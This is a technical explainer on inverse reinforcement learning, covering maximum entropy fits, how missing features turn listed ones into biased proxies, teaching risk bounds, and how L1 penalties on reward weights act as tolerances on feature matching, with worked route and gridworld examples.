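# Inverse reinforcement learning with the wrong features, and what L1 penalties on reward weights can and cannot repair

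## Learning a reward as a weighted sum of features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which scores each situation with a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave IRL its first formal treatment. Researchers have since used IRL to predict taxi drivers' routes and to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), the helicopter work inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights.

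A feature is a measured property of a state or of a whole trajectory, such as the miles of motorway on a route or the number of left turns. Many IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer picked in advance, and learn only the weights. This assumption is convenient but often wrong, because drivers also care about things that nobody thought to measure. An algorithm with an incomplete list of features still returns a weight for every feature on the list. Practitioners often add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, to limit the number of nonzero weights and to tolerate errors in the data. How much the penalty can help when a feature is missing depends on the fitting method to which it is added.

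### Policies and feature expectations

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which say how likely each next state is once an agent takes a given action in a given state. It also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken, and the discounted return of that trajectory is

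R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is its average discounted return.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k feature values, each between 0 and 1, and w is a list of k reward weights. Their driving simulator has 15 features. Five record which lane the car is in, counting the two off-road strips as lanes, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. Because the weights stay the same at every step, they come outside the average:

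value of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature. For a linear reward, a policy affects its value only through these k numbers. A learner can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_D, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded trajectories.

Suppose a learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations μ(π) lie within a distance d of μ_D. The difference in value between the learner's policy and the demonstrator's is w·(μ(π) − μ_D), whose magnitude is at most d times the length of w. So if the true weight vector has length 1 or less, the value of the learner's policy is within d of the demonstrator's. This holds for every such w, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true one.

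### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The IRL problem is to find a reward that explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP without its reward. Early work took "explains" to mean that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for the reward, which leaves far too many answers. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still treats this reward ambiguity as central to the subject.

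Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change the reward without changing which policy is best. It takes any function Φ that gives a number to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. The lane weights in the driving simulator allow a simpler change of this kind. The car is always in exactly one of the five lanes, so adding the same number to all five lane weights changes the value of every policy by the same amount. A positive weight on the right lane is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the other four.

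Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible under several accounts of how the demonstrator behaves, assuming unlimited data. The most rewards remain possible when the demonstrator behaves optimally. If the demonstrator instead chooses noisily, with better actions more likely by a known formula, then in a fixed environment the possible rewards differ only by potential shaping and by how reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes, with the average unchanged. Fewer rewards remain possible because noisy choices reveal how much better one action is than another, while optimal choices reveal only which is best.

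Abbeel and Ng avoid the ambiguity by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations instead of identifying the reward. Their max-margin algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It then looks for the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. A standard reinforcement learning routine finds the best policy for those weights, that policy joins the list, and the search repeats until the margin drops below a chosen threshold. At that point some mixture of the listed policies, with one picked at random at the start of each run, has feature expectations within the threshold of μ_D, and the bound above guarantees its performance. Because the guarantee rests only on matching feature expectations, Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward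 function correctly". The weights looked sensible in the simulator, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. The weight on collisions was −0.077 after a demonstration of careful driving and +0.234 after a demonstration of hitting as many cars as possible.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Feature expectations are averages, and many distributions over trajectories share the same averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. Any other choice would favor some trajectories without a basis in the features.

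The derivation is short when there are finitely many trajectories and actions have certain outcomes. Write φ(τ) for the discounted feature totals of trajectory τ. The task is to choose probabilities P(τ) that maximise the entropy −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and Σ P(τ)φ(τ) = μ_D. Attach a multiplier c to the first constraint and a vector of multipliers w to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero. The result is log P(τ) = w·φ(τ) + c − 1, or

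P(τ | w) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

The multipliers are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7.

To fit w, one maximises the probability of the demonstrations. Averaged over them, the log-likelihood is

L(w) = w·μ_D − log Z(w)

Differentiating log Z(w) gives the average of φ(τ) under the model, which is the model's own feature expectations μ(w). The gradient is therefore

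∇L(w) = μ_D − μ(w)

that is, demonstrated minus modelled feature expectations. If the demonstrator's routes contain more motorway than the model's routes, the weight on motorway goes up, and the fit stops when the two agree on every feature. L has no false peaks, because its matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model. It can have flat directions, and these are exactly the changes to w that add the same amount to every trajectory's reward, like the common shift in the lane weights.

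Suppose two routes differ only in that one has an extra left turn, and a driver takes that route on one trip in four. If w is the weight on left turns, the model gives the route with the extra turn a probability of exp(w)/(1 + exp(w)), which equals ¼ when w = −log 3, about −1.10. A zero reward no longer fits, because it predicts an even split. Doubling the weight to −2.20 also changes the prediction, from odds of three to one against the extra turn to nine to one. In this model, the overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the driver picks the better route. If the driver never takes the extra turn, the fitted weight goes towards minus infinity.

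Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, which they divided into about 13,000 trips. They described each route by 22 counts of miles (by road type, speed and number of lanes) and turns (by kind), and fitted the weights over a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of every possible route. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a competing margin-based method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. These are modest but real gains in prediction on messy data.

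Random outcomes complicate the formula, because the probability of a trajectory then depends on luck as well as choice. The obvious repair multiplies exp(w·φ(τ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the way, and Ziebart and colleagues used it as an approximation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it can go wrong: a large enough reward outweighs any improbability, so the model predicts that people will gamble on unlikely good outcomes as though they could choose them. The causal version, which Ziebart developed later, maximises only the entropy of the actions, each conditioned on what the agent knows when it acts. Its solution works backwards from the end of the task:

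Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a) over actions a, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

These are the standard equations for an optimal policy, except that the middle one uses a softened maximum. The gradient is again the demonstrated feature expectations minus the modelled ones. The causal version reduces to the trajectory formula above when outcomes are certain, the start is fixed and there is no discounting.

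### Acting like the demonstrator, and learning what the demonstrator values

IRL has had two purposes from the beginning. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell hoped both to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward that makes them behave well. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir explicitly separated the two tasks: apprenticeship learning, which produces a policy, and preference elicitation, which aims to learn the reward itself.

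The purposes call for different measures of success. For acting, Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the value of the learned policy with the value of the demonstrator's policy under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so it only works in experiments where somebody set it. For learning values, the raw distance between the learned reward and the true one is a natural but poor measure, because two rewards can be far apart numerically and have the same optimal policies, or agree almost everywhere and produce quite different behaviour.

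Under a cleaner test from Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer for that use. Finding a good policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place usually passes this test. Moving the reward to a new environment may fail it badly. They prove that when a reward may depend on the next state, the data can leave the average reward completely undetermined for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features removes much of this ambiguity because it rules out most of the alternative rewards, but it may also rule out the true one.

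### Misspecified features, noisy choices and wrong models of choice

A feature set is misspecified when no choice of weights gives the demonstrator's true reward or an equivalent one, such as one that differs only by potential shaping. The true reward can be written as R* = w*·φ + ε, where ε is the residual reward that the features cannot express. A residual arises easily, as in the taxi study, where Ziebart and colleagues assume that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but no feature measures safety or stress directly. The reward reflects these two concerns only through proxies such as road type, speed, lanes and turns. In principle, a designer could fit any reward by giving every state-action pair its own feature, as Abbeel and Ng point out. But the fitted reward would provide no information about situations missing from the demonstrations.

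Noisy demonstrations are a separate problem. A driver may miss an exit or pick the slower of two similar routes. Maximum entropy IRL allows for this by giving every feasible trajectory some probability. A small sample of trips also makes μ_D inexact, and collecting more trips reduces that error but not ε.

The learner may also have the right features but the wrong model of how people choose. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. In a common alternative, the driver compares the best achievable outcome of each action at each junction, which gives the separate path a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. If a driver uses all three paths equally often, fitting the alternative model gives the two overlapping paths a reward that is higher by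 log 2, or about 0.69, even though the driver is indifferent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention other ways people depart from the standard models, including sensitivity to risk and a tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the far. They also prove that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied the case where the learner is mistaken about which options the demonstrator had.

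A maximum entropy fit can converge even if the driver was careless, the model of how the driver makes choices was wrong, or a feature was missing, because its gradient reaches zero when the modelled feature expectations equal the demonstrated ones.

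## What the fit returns when a feature that matters is missing

In the decomposition R* = w*·φ + ε, w* is the vector of weights the demonstrator puts on the listed features, and the residual reward ε comes from whatever the list omits. A maximum entropy fit has no term for ε, so it returns the weights whose distribution over trajectories is closest to the demonstrator's, and these usually differ from w*. If a listed feature tends to occur with the missing one, it becomes a proxy feature, and its fitted weight includes some of the missing feature's effect on reward.

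Arora and Doshi treat IRL with an incomplete feature list as an extension of the original problem, in which the learner has to find the missing features as well as the reward. The ordinary fit finds only the reward and assumes the list is complete.

### The closest distribution that the features allow

"Closest" has a precise meaning here. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly a distribution Q describes outcomes that really come from a distribution P:

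D(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ)/Q(τ)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let P_D be the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and P(τ | w) the model's. Splitting the logarithm gives

D(P_D‖P_w) = Σ P_D(τ) log P_D(τ) − Σ P_D(τ) log P(τ | w)

The first sum doesn't depend on w. Once there are enough demonstrations for their frequencies to converge to P_D, the second sum is the average log-likelihood L(w) that the fit maximises. Raising the likelihood therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, so the maximum likelihood weights minimise the divergence.

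This argument holds even if no w reproduces P_D. The smallest divergence is then greater than zero, but the fit still converges to what statisticians call the pseudo-true value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a text on statistical inference, describes this value as the procedure's actual target under misspecification and warns that it can be dangerous if the analyst wanted some other quantity. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Akaike connected earlier work by Huber to the KL divergence in 1972, and White developed the idea in the early 1980s.

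For models of the maximum entropy form one can say more. Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995), in *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, prove that exactly one distribution both matches the feature averages and has the exponential form (or is a limit of such distributions). Calling its weights ŵ, they also show that for every other w

D(P_D‖P_w) = D(P_D‖P_ŵ) + D(P_ŵ‖P_w)

The first term on the right is a floor that no choice of weights can lower. *Minimax entropy* (2025) shows that it equals the entropy of the fitted distribution minus the entropy of the true one, so the fitted distribution is always at least as spread out as the demonstrator's. The fit attributes some of the regularity in the demonstrations to the proxies and treats the rest as noise, which makes the demonstrator look less consistent than they are.

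The result is much the same when actions have random outcomes, because maximum causal entropy IRL also matches feature expectations. But with discounting, the quantity it maximises isn't a true probability, as Gleave and Toyer point out. Interpreting the result as the closest fit is therefore exactly right only when γ = 1.

The divergence weights each trajectory by how often the demonstrator takes it, not by how much reward is at stake, so a fit with low divergence can still be bad by the demonstrator's standards.

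### Ten routes and one visible feature

Suppose a driver has ten routes to choose from. Five keep clear of pedestrians, and four of those are slow. The other five go through crowds of pedestrians, and only one of those is slow. The driver gets a reward of 2 for keeping clear and doesn't care about speed. The driver chooses by the exponential (softmax) rule that the maximum entropy model assumes, so the learner has the right model of choice. The learner also has unlimited data, but its only feature is slowness, which is 1 for a slow route and 0 for a fast one.

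Each clear route has weight e² ≈ 7.39 in the driver's choice and each other route has weight 1. The total is 5 × 7.39 + 5 = 41.95, so the driver takes each clear route on 17.6% of trips and each of the others on 2.4%. The driver takes a clear route on 88.1% of trips. The driver also takes a slow route on 72.8% of trips, but only because four of the five clear routes are slow, compared with one of the others.

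The learner has to reproduce that 72.8%. Five of the ten routes are slow, so with weight w on slowness the model takes a slow route with probability exp(w)/(1 + exp(w)). Setting this equal to 0.7285 gives

ŵ = ln(0.7285/0.2715) = 0.99

The correct weight is zero. A weight of 0.99, read as a preference, would mean that this driver likes slow routes enough to choose a given slow route 2.7 times as often as a given fast one.

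| Kind of route | Number of routes | Driver's share of trips | Fitted model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, slow | 4 | 70.5% | 58.3% |
| Clear, fast | 1 | 17.6% | 5.4% |
| Through pedestrians, slow | 1 | 2.4% | 14.6% |
| Through pedestrians, fast | 4 | 9.5% | 21.7% |

A learner that drives according to the fitted model keeps clear on 58.3% + 5.4% = 63.7% of trips. That is better than the 50% it would get by picking routes at random, but well short of 88.1%. The fit is worst for the one slow route through pedestrians, which the model takes six times as often as the driver does. If the learner instead picked at random among the five slow routes, it would keep clear on 80% of trips.

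The fitted weight of 0.99 is wrong, but it brings the model closer to the driver's distribution than the correct weight of zero does. The divergence is 0.328 at zero and 0.219 at 0.99, the lowest this model can reach. That minimum matches the difference between the model's entropy (2.194) and the driver's (1.975). More trips would not correct the weight. With 1,000 trips, its standard error is about 0.07, so the correct value is about fourteen standard errors away, and with 10,000 the wrong weight would look even more certain.

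How much weight a proxy gets depends on how it varies with the missing feature across the available routes. While rewards are small, adding a reward shifts the average of a feature by roughly the covariance between the two. For a single feature, the matching condition then gives

ŵ ≈ w* + Cov(φ, ε)/Var(φ)

This has the same form as omitted-variable bias in linear regression. If the ten routes are equally likely, the covariance is 0.3 and the variance is 0.25, so the formula gives a weight of 1.2. The exact weight is lower because the formula is accurate only for small rewards, and the reward here is 2. If slowness were equally common among the clear routes and the others, the fitted weight would correctly be zero, but the learner would keep clear only half the time.

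The fitted weight on a proxy can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the driver mildly dislikes slow routes, with a weight of −0.5, and still gets a reward of 2 for keeping clear. The driver then takes slow routes on 61.9% of trips, and a fit without the keeping-clear feature gives slowness a weight of +0.49.

The same effect has appeared when real people correct robots. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a person push on a robot arm to keep a coffee mug upright, when the arm's only relevant feature was the distance to the table. The standard update treated the pushes as evidence about that distance and changed the distance's weight, and the arm's path began to oscillate. In another example, a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but the learner's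 only features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. The inference spread almost evenly over all the possible weightings and rated the demonstrator as close to random.

Learned features can be proxies too. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), models trained on corrections to a robot's motion had to learn a feature that concerned a laptop. They all gave high values to the area where the laptop and a cup had started, instead of tying the feature to the laptop itself. This fitted the corrections just as well because the laptop hadn't moved.

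### How much performance a residual can cost

Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) write in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot with missing features "may learn a completely different and undesired behavior". Abbeel and Ng are more reassuring. They remark that when there is a residual ε, their learner does worse than the expert by no more than O(‖ε‖∞), where ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute value of ε in any state and O means "up to a constant factor". They give no proof, but there is a short one.

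The value of a policy π under the true reward has two parts:

V(π) = w*·μ(π) + E[Σ γᵗ ε(sₜ)]

Since ε never exceeds ‖ε‖∞ in size, the second part is at most ‖ε‖∞(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) in size. Now compare the demonstrator's policy π_D with a learner's policy π whose feature expectations are within d of μ_D. If w* has length 1 or less, the first parts differ by at most d, as they did when there was no residual. The second parts can differ by twice their maximum size, if the residual helps the demonstrator everywhere and hurts the learner everywhere. So

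V(π_D) − V(π) ≤ d + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ)

The O notation omits the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 for the discount factor of 0.99 that Abbeel and Ng use in their gridworld experiments. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire include the same term explicitly in the guarantee for their own algorithm. They use the smallest ‖ε‖∞ that any permitted weights can achieve and call it the representation error of the features. They can use the smallest value because the derivation holds for any split of R* into a weighted sum and a remainder, not only the split that reflects what the demonstrator cares about.

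The factor of 200 is less severe than it sounds, because values add up over the same horizon. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, two policies can differ in value by up to 2/(1 − γ), so the residual's contribution to the bound is ‖ε‖∞ times the largest possible difference. A residual of 0.01 lowers the value by at most 1% of that difference, but a good policy and a mediocre one may also differ by only 1% of it. When the feature list omits something that matters as much as anything else, such as hitting a pedestrian, ‖ε‖∞ is near 1 and almost any policy satisfies the bound.

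In the ten-route example, the bound rules nothing out. A trip there is a single choice, so the factor is 2. The residual is 2 on clear routes and 0 on the others. Subtracting 1 from every route's reward leaves all comparisons unchanged and reduces the residual to ±1. No weight on slowness can reduce it further, because the fast routes include both clear routes and others. The bound on the shortfall is therefore 2, which is the full range of the driver's reward (0 to 2). The learner's actual shortfall is 2 × (0.881 − 0.637) = 0.49.

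The bound is loose partly because it uses the residual at the worst state. When the features match exactly, the shortfall is the difference between the discounted residuals that the two policies collect. A state with a large residual therefore adds nothing to the shortfall if the learner and the demonstrator visit it equally often. Checking this requires measuring ε, and anyone who could measure ε could add it to the feature list.

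The rest of the slack reflects a real danger. A learner could match the driver's 72.8% by taking the one slow route through pedestrians on 72.8% of trips and fast routes through pedestrians on the rest. It would never keep clear of them, and its shortfall would be 1.76. Another learner could match the same figure and keep clear every time. The maximum entropy fit falls between the two because it spreads its choices out, not because of the matching condition.

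### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study how far apart two policies can be when they match on everything the learner observes. They illustrate the problem with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The full description of a state has one feature for each cell, but the learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the middle cell.

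The best policy heads right and then alternates between the two rightmost cells, and its mirror image does the same on the left. Both pass through the middle cell equally often and equally early, so their visible feature expectations are identical. A learner that matches these expectations perfectly may therefore end up with the mirror image, which is the worst possible policy. With γ = 0.9 and the rewards as listed, the best policy is worth 6.2 on average and its mirror image −6.2. A maximum entropy learner would end up with neither, because it learns a reward that treats left and right alike, and its policy's average value would be exactly zero.

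Haug and colleagues point out that a worse demonstration would be safer here. Suppose the teacher goes to the middle cell and then alternates between it and the cell to its right. The only other deterministic policy that matches this one is its mirror image, which alternates between the middle and the cell to the left. At the same discount factor, the two policies are worth 2.1 and −2.1. The teacher gives up two thirds of the value, but the learner's worst case improves from −6.2 to −2.1.

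To make this general, let ψ(s) be the full list of k features on which the true reward depends, so that R*(s) = u·ψ(s), with the weight vector u scaled to length 1. The learner's features are φ(s) = Aψ(s), where A is a matrix that Haug and colleagues call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case A just picks out some of the features and drops the others, but it can also blend them. The kernel of A, written ker A, is the set of vectors v with Av = 0. These are the directions in which the true features can change without any change in the learner's. The teaching risk is

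ρ(A; u) = the largest value of u·v over all v in ker A with length at most 1

The teaching risk is the length of r, the part of u that lies in ker A. It is 0 when the learner's features can express the whole reward and 1 when they can express none of it. The same r determines the residual. Since u = Aᵀc + r for some c, the reward is R* = c·φ + r·ψ, and the residual is ε = r·ψ.

In the five-cell world, u has no component on the middle cell, so u lies entirely in ker A and the teaching risk is 1. For the ten routes, the full features are slowness and keeping clear, u is (0, 1), and A is the row (1 0). The kernel of A consists of the multiples of (0, 1), which include u, so the teaching risk is again 1.

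Theorem 1 turns the teaching risk into a guarantee. Let m(π) be the expectations of the full features under π, and suppose that the learner's visible feature expectations are within d of the teacher's. Then

|u·(m(π_D) − m(π))| < d/σ(A) + ρ(A; u) · diam

The left side is the gap in true performance. In the first term on the right, σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales the length of any vector at right angles to its kernel. If a relevant feature has only a slight effect on A's output, σ(A) is small, and a small visible mismatch may hide a large real one. More accurate imitation shrinks this term. In the second term, diam is the largest distance between the full feature expectations of any two policies, which measures how much policies can differ in the environment. Better imitation and more demonstrations don't affect this term.

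The proof splits m(π_D) − m(π) into a part perpendicular to ker A and a part inside ker A. Because u has length 1, the first part changes the performance by at most its own length, which is less than d/σ(A). The second part has length at most diam, and by the definition of teaching risk, each unit of that length changes the performance by at most ρ.

For the ten routes the visible match is exact, so the first term is zero. The full feature expectations are the share of slow trips and the share of clear trips. They can lie anywhere in a unit square, so diam is √2 and the theorem allows a gap of up to 1.41. But u is scaled so that keeping clear is worth 1 here, which means no gap can exceed 1 and the theorem's bound rules out nothing. The actual gap is 0.24.

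ρ has two practical problems as a measure of danger. Computing it requires the true weights, which a teacher knows but a designer is still trying to discover. It also depends on the units of the features. The driver who mildly dislikes slowness has weights of −0.5 and 2, which gives a teaching risk of 2/√(0.5² + 2²) = 0.97. If the designer records slowness as 0.1 instead of 1, the driver's weight on it becomes −5 and the teaching risk drops to 0.37, even though the driver, the routes and the danger to pedestrians haven't changed.

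Haug and colleagues also prove (Proposition 1) that when the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy is not optimal for any nonzero reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the achievable feature expectations form a solid region with a smooth boundary. An optimal policy then sits at a boundary point where u is perpendicular to the surface. If u has a component in ker A, some direction invisible to the learner leads from that point into the interior. The learner's features have the same values at the boundary point and at an interior point reached this way, so the two points score equally on any reward the learner can express. A small move from an interior point can always improve a nonzero linear reward, so neither point is optimal for such a reward.

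The smoothness assumption fails in a finite MDP. The achievable feature expectations there are averages over finitely many deterministic policies, so the region has flat faces and sharp corners, and a corner can stay optimal when the reward changes. If the earlier driver, with weights of −0.5 and 2, always picks the best route, which is the clear fast one, then a negative weight on slowness makes that route optimal for the learner too, tied with the four fast routes through pedestrians. So the demonstrations can be optimal under the learner's features even when the missing feature is worth four times as much as the visible one.

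When the teaching risk ρ is small, Theorem 2 limits the conflict that Proposition 1 describes. Under the same assumption, there is a unit weight vector on the learner's features under which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy by at most diam · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. This bound goes to zero as ρ does, but it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, so it provides no information for the ten routes.

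Haug and colleagues tested how the teaching risk relates to performance in 20 × 20 gridworlds with 100 true features, one for each 2 × 2 block of cells. They drew random reward weights and random worldviews with between 1 and 100 rows, and used Abbeel and Ng's method to train each learner to match an optimal teacher. Performance varied less from learner to learner as the teaching risk fell, as expected from Theorem 1. But many learners did well even with a fairly high teaching risk, and the researchers call their bound overly conservative in general. High risk did less harm when there was little discounting, because a learner could then do well by travelling to a distant rewarding cell it knew about, even if it didn't know about nearer ones.

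The conservatism arises partly because the teaching risk depends only on A and u, not on how features correlate in the environment. Suppose all five clear routes were slow and the other five fast. The teaching risk would still be 1, but a learner that matched the driver's share of slow trips would also match the driver's share of clear trips exactly, as long as it had the same ten routes to choose from.

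## What an L1 penalty on the weights does to the fit

An L1 penalty subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights from the objective a fit maximises, so its effect depends on that objective. The earliest IRL algorithm used the penalty to choose among rewards that already explained the expert's behaviour perfectly. In a maximum entropy fit, the penalty determines how far the model's feature expectations may lie from the demonstrator's. This tolerance allows for some errors in the features but not for a missing feature.

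### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell began with a finite number of states and a learner that knows the expert's whole policy. This version has no features. The reward is a list R with one number for each state. To keep the notation short, number the actions in each state so that the expert always takes action 1, and let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a. The expert's values in all the states are then V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, and the expert is optimal exactly when

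(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state, for every other action a

The left side compares the expected value of the next state after the expert's action with its expected value after action a.

Many rewards satisfy this condition, including zero everywhere. Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and among those they prefer simple ones. As Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restates their program, it looks for the R that maximises

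Σₛ minₐ [(P₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the optimality condition and to a cap, |R(s)| ≤ R_max. Here P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s, and ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute rewards. A larger λ leaves fewer states with a reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* compares the penalty to regularisation in supervised learning, where it also serves to keep the answer simple.

Above some threshold λ₀, the best reward is zero everywhere. The threshold exists because doubling every reward doubles both the margin and the penalty. If a pattern of rewards has a margin larger than its penalty, enlarging it improves the objective until some state reaches the cap. Fischer suggests a λ just below λ₀, which gives the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive a formula for the threshold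 and search for it by repeated halving. They also ran the program with λ = 2 on a 16 × 16 gridworld in which moves didn't always go in the intended direction. The optimal policy for the recovered reward agreed with the true policy in 94% of states, and the recovered and true rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 would mean they were proportional).

In this program the expert must be exactly optimal whatever the value of λ, so adjusting λ can't make the fit tolerate errors. If the recorded behaviour isn't optimal for any informative reward, only constant rewards satisfy the condition, and the penalty then selects the zero reward. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is likely when an animal in an experiment pursues conflicting subgoals one after another. To address this, they split the recording wherever the subgoal changes and fit a separate reward to each segment, requiring optimality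 only in the states visited in that segment.

A small L1 norm does protect against one kind of error, which is error in the estimated transition probabilities. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to the expert's action beating every other action by at least 1 in every state under the estimated transitions. Suppose some reward with ‖R‖₁ = 1 achieves a true margin of β, and the estimates put each coefficient in the optimality condition off by at most b, where b < β. These errors change a reward's margin by at most b‖R‖₁. Scaling the good reward up by 1/(β − b) therefore satisfies the estimated constraints, so the solution's norm is at most 1/(β − b). The solution's true margin is then at least 1 − b/(β − b), which is nonnegative if b ≤ β/2. With enough data to get b that low, the expert is also optimal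 for the learned reward under the true transitions.

For large state spaces, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features. Zero may then be the only such reward under which the expert is optimal, so they soften the constraints. According to Fischer, the softened program samples a set of states and, for each one, subtracts the expected value of the next state after the best alternative action from the expected value after the expert's action. It then adds up the differences, counting negative ones double. The factor of two is heuristic. This version has no L1 term and instead limits each weight to between −1 and 1.

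Suppose a driver takes the quieter of two roads at every junction, but the learner's only feature is slowness, so quietness is missing. Each junction has one slow road and one fast road, the quiet road is the slow one at a fraction q of the junctions, and a choice at one junction doesn't affect later ones. A positive weight w on slowness gains w at those junctions and loses 2w at the rest, for an average of (3q − 2)w. A negative weight averages (1 − 3q)|w|. The program therefore returns a weight of zero when q is between ⅓ and ⅔, and jumps to the limit of 1 when q is above ⅔. At q = 0.8 it gives slowness the largest allowed weight, even though the driver doesn't care about speed.

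### Why a penalty on the weights is a tolerance on the features

In maximum entropy IRL, λ has an exact meaning in terms of feature expectations. The unpenalised fit finds the most spread-out distribution over trajectories that matches every demonstrated feature expectation. Now allow a mismatch of up to λ in each feature j:

−λ ≤ μ_D,j − μ_j(P) ≤ λ

where μ_j(P) is the average of feature j under the distribution P. Each feature now has two inequalities, so it needs two multipliers, neither of them negative. Let a_j belong to the limit on falling short of the demonstrator and b_j to the limit on overshooting. The Lagrangian adds each multiplier times the room left in its constraint to the entropy H(P):

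H(P) + Σ a_j[λ − (μ_D,j − μ_j(P))] + Σ b_j[λ + (μ_D,j − μ_j(P))]

With w_j = a_j − b_j, this becomes

H(P) + w·μ(P) − w·μ_D + λ Σ (a_j + b_j)

For fixed multipliers, the distribution that maximises this is the familiar exp(w·φ(τ))/Z(w), at which H(P) + w·μ(P) equals log Z(w). What remains is to minimise log Z(w) − w·μ_D + λ Σ (a_j + b_j) over the multipliers. For a given w_j, the smallest possible a_j + b_j is |w_j|, which happens when one of the two is zero. Since L(w) = w·μ_D − log Z(w), the problem is now to maximise

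L(w) − λ‖w‖₁

This is the penalised likelihood. The two problems have the same solution because entropy is concave and the constraints are linear.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, credit Kazama and Tsujii (2003) with this correspondence and prove a general version for any convex penalty. They were mapping where bird species live from recorded sightings, not working on IRL. Haffner, Phillips and Schapire, in *Efficient Multiclass Implementations of L1-Regularized Maximum Entropy*, use the same pair of problems to build classifiers.

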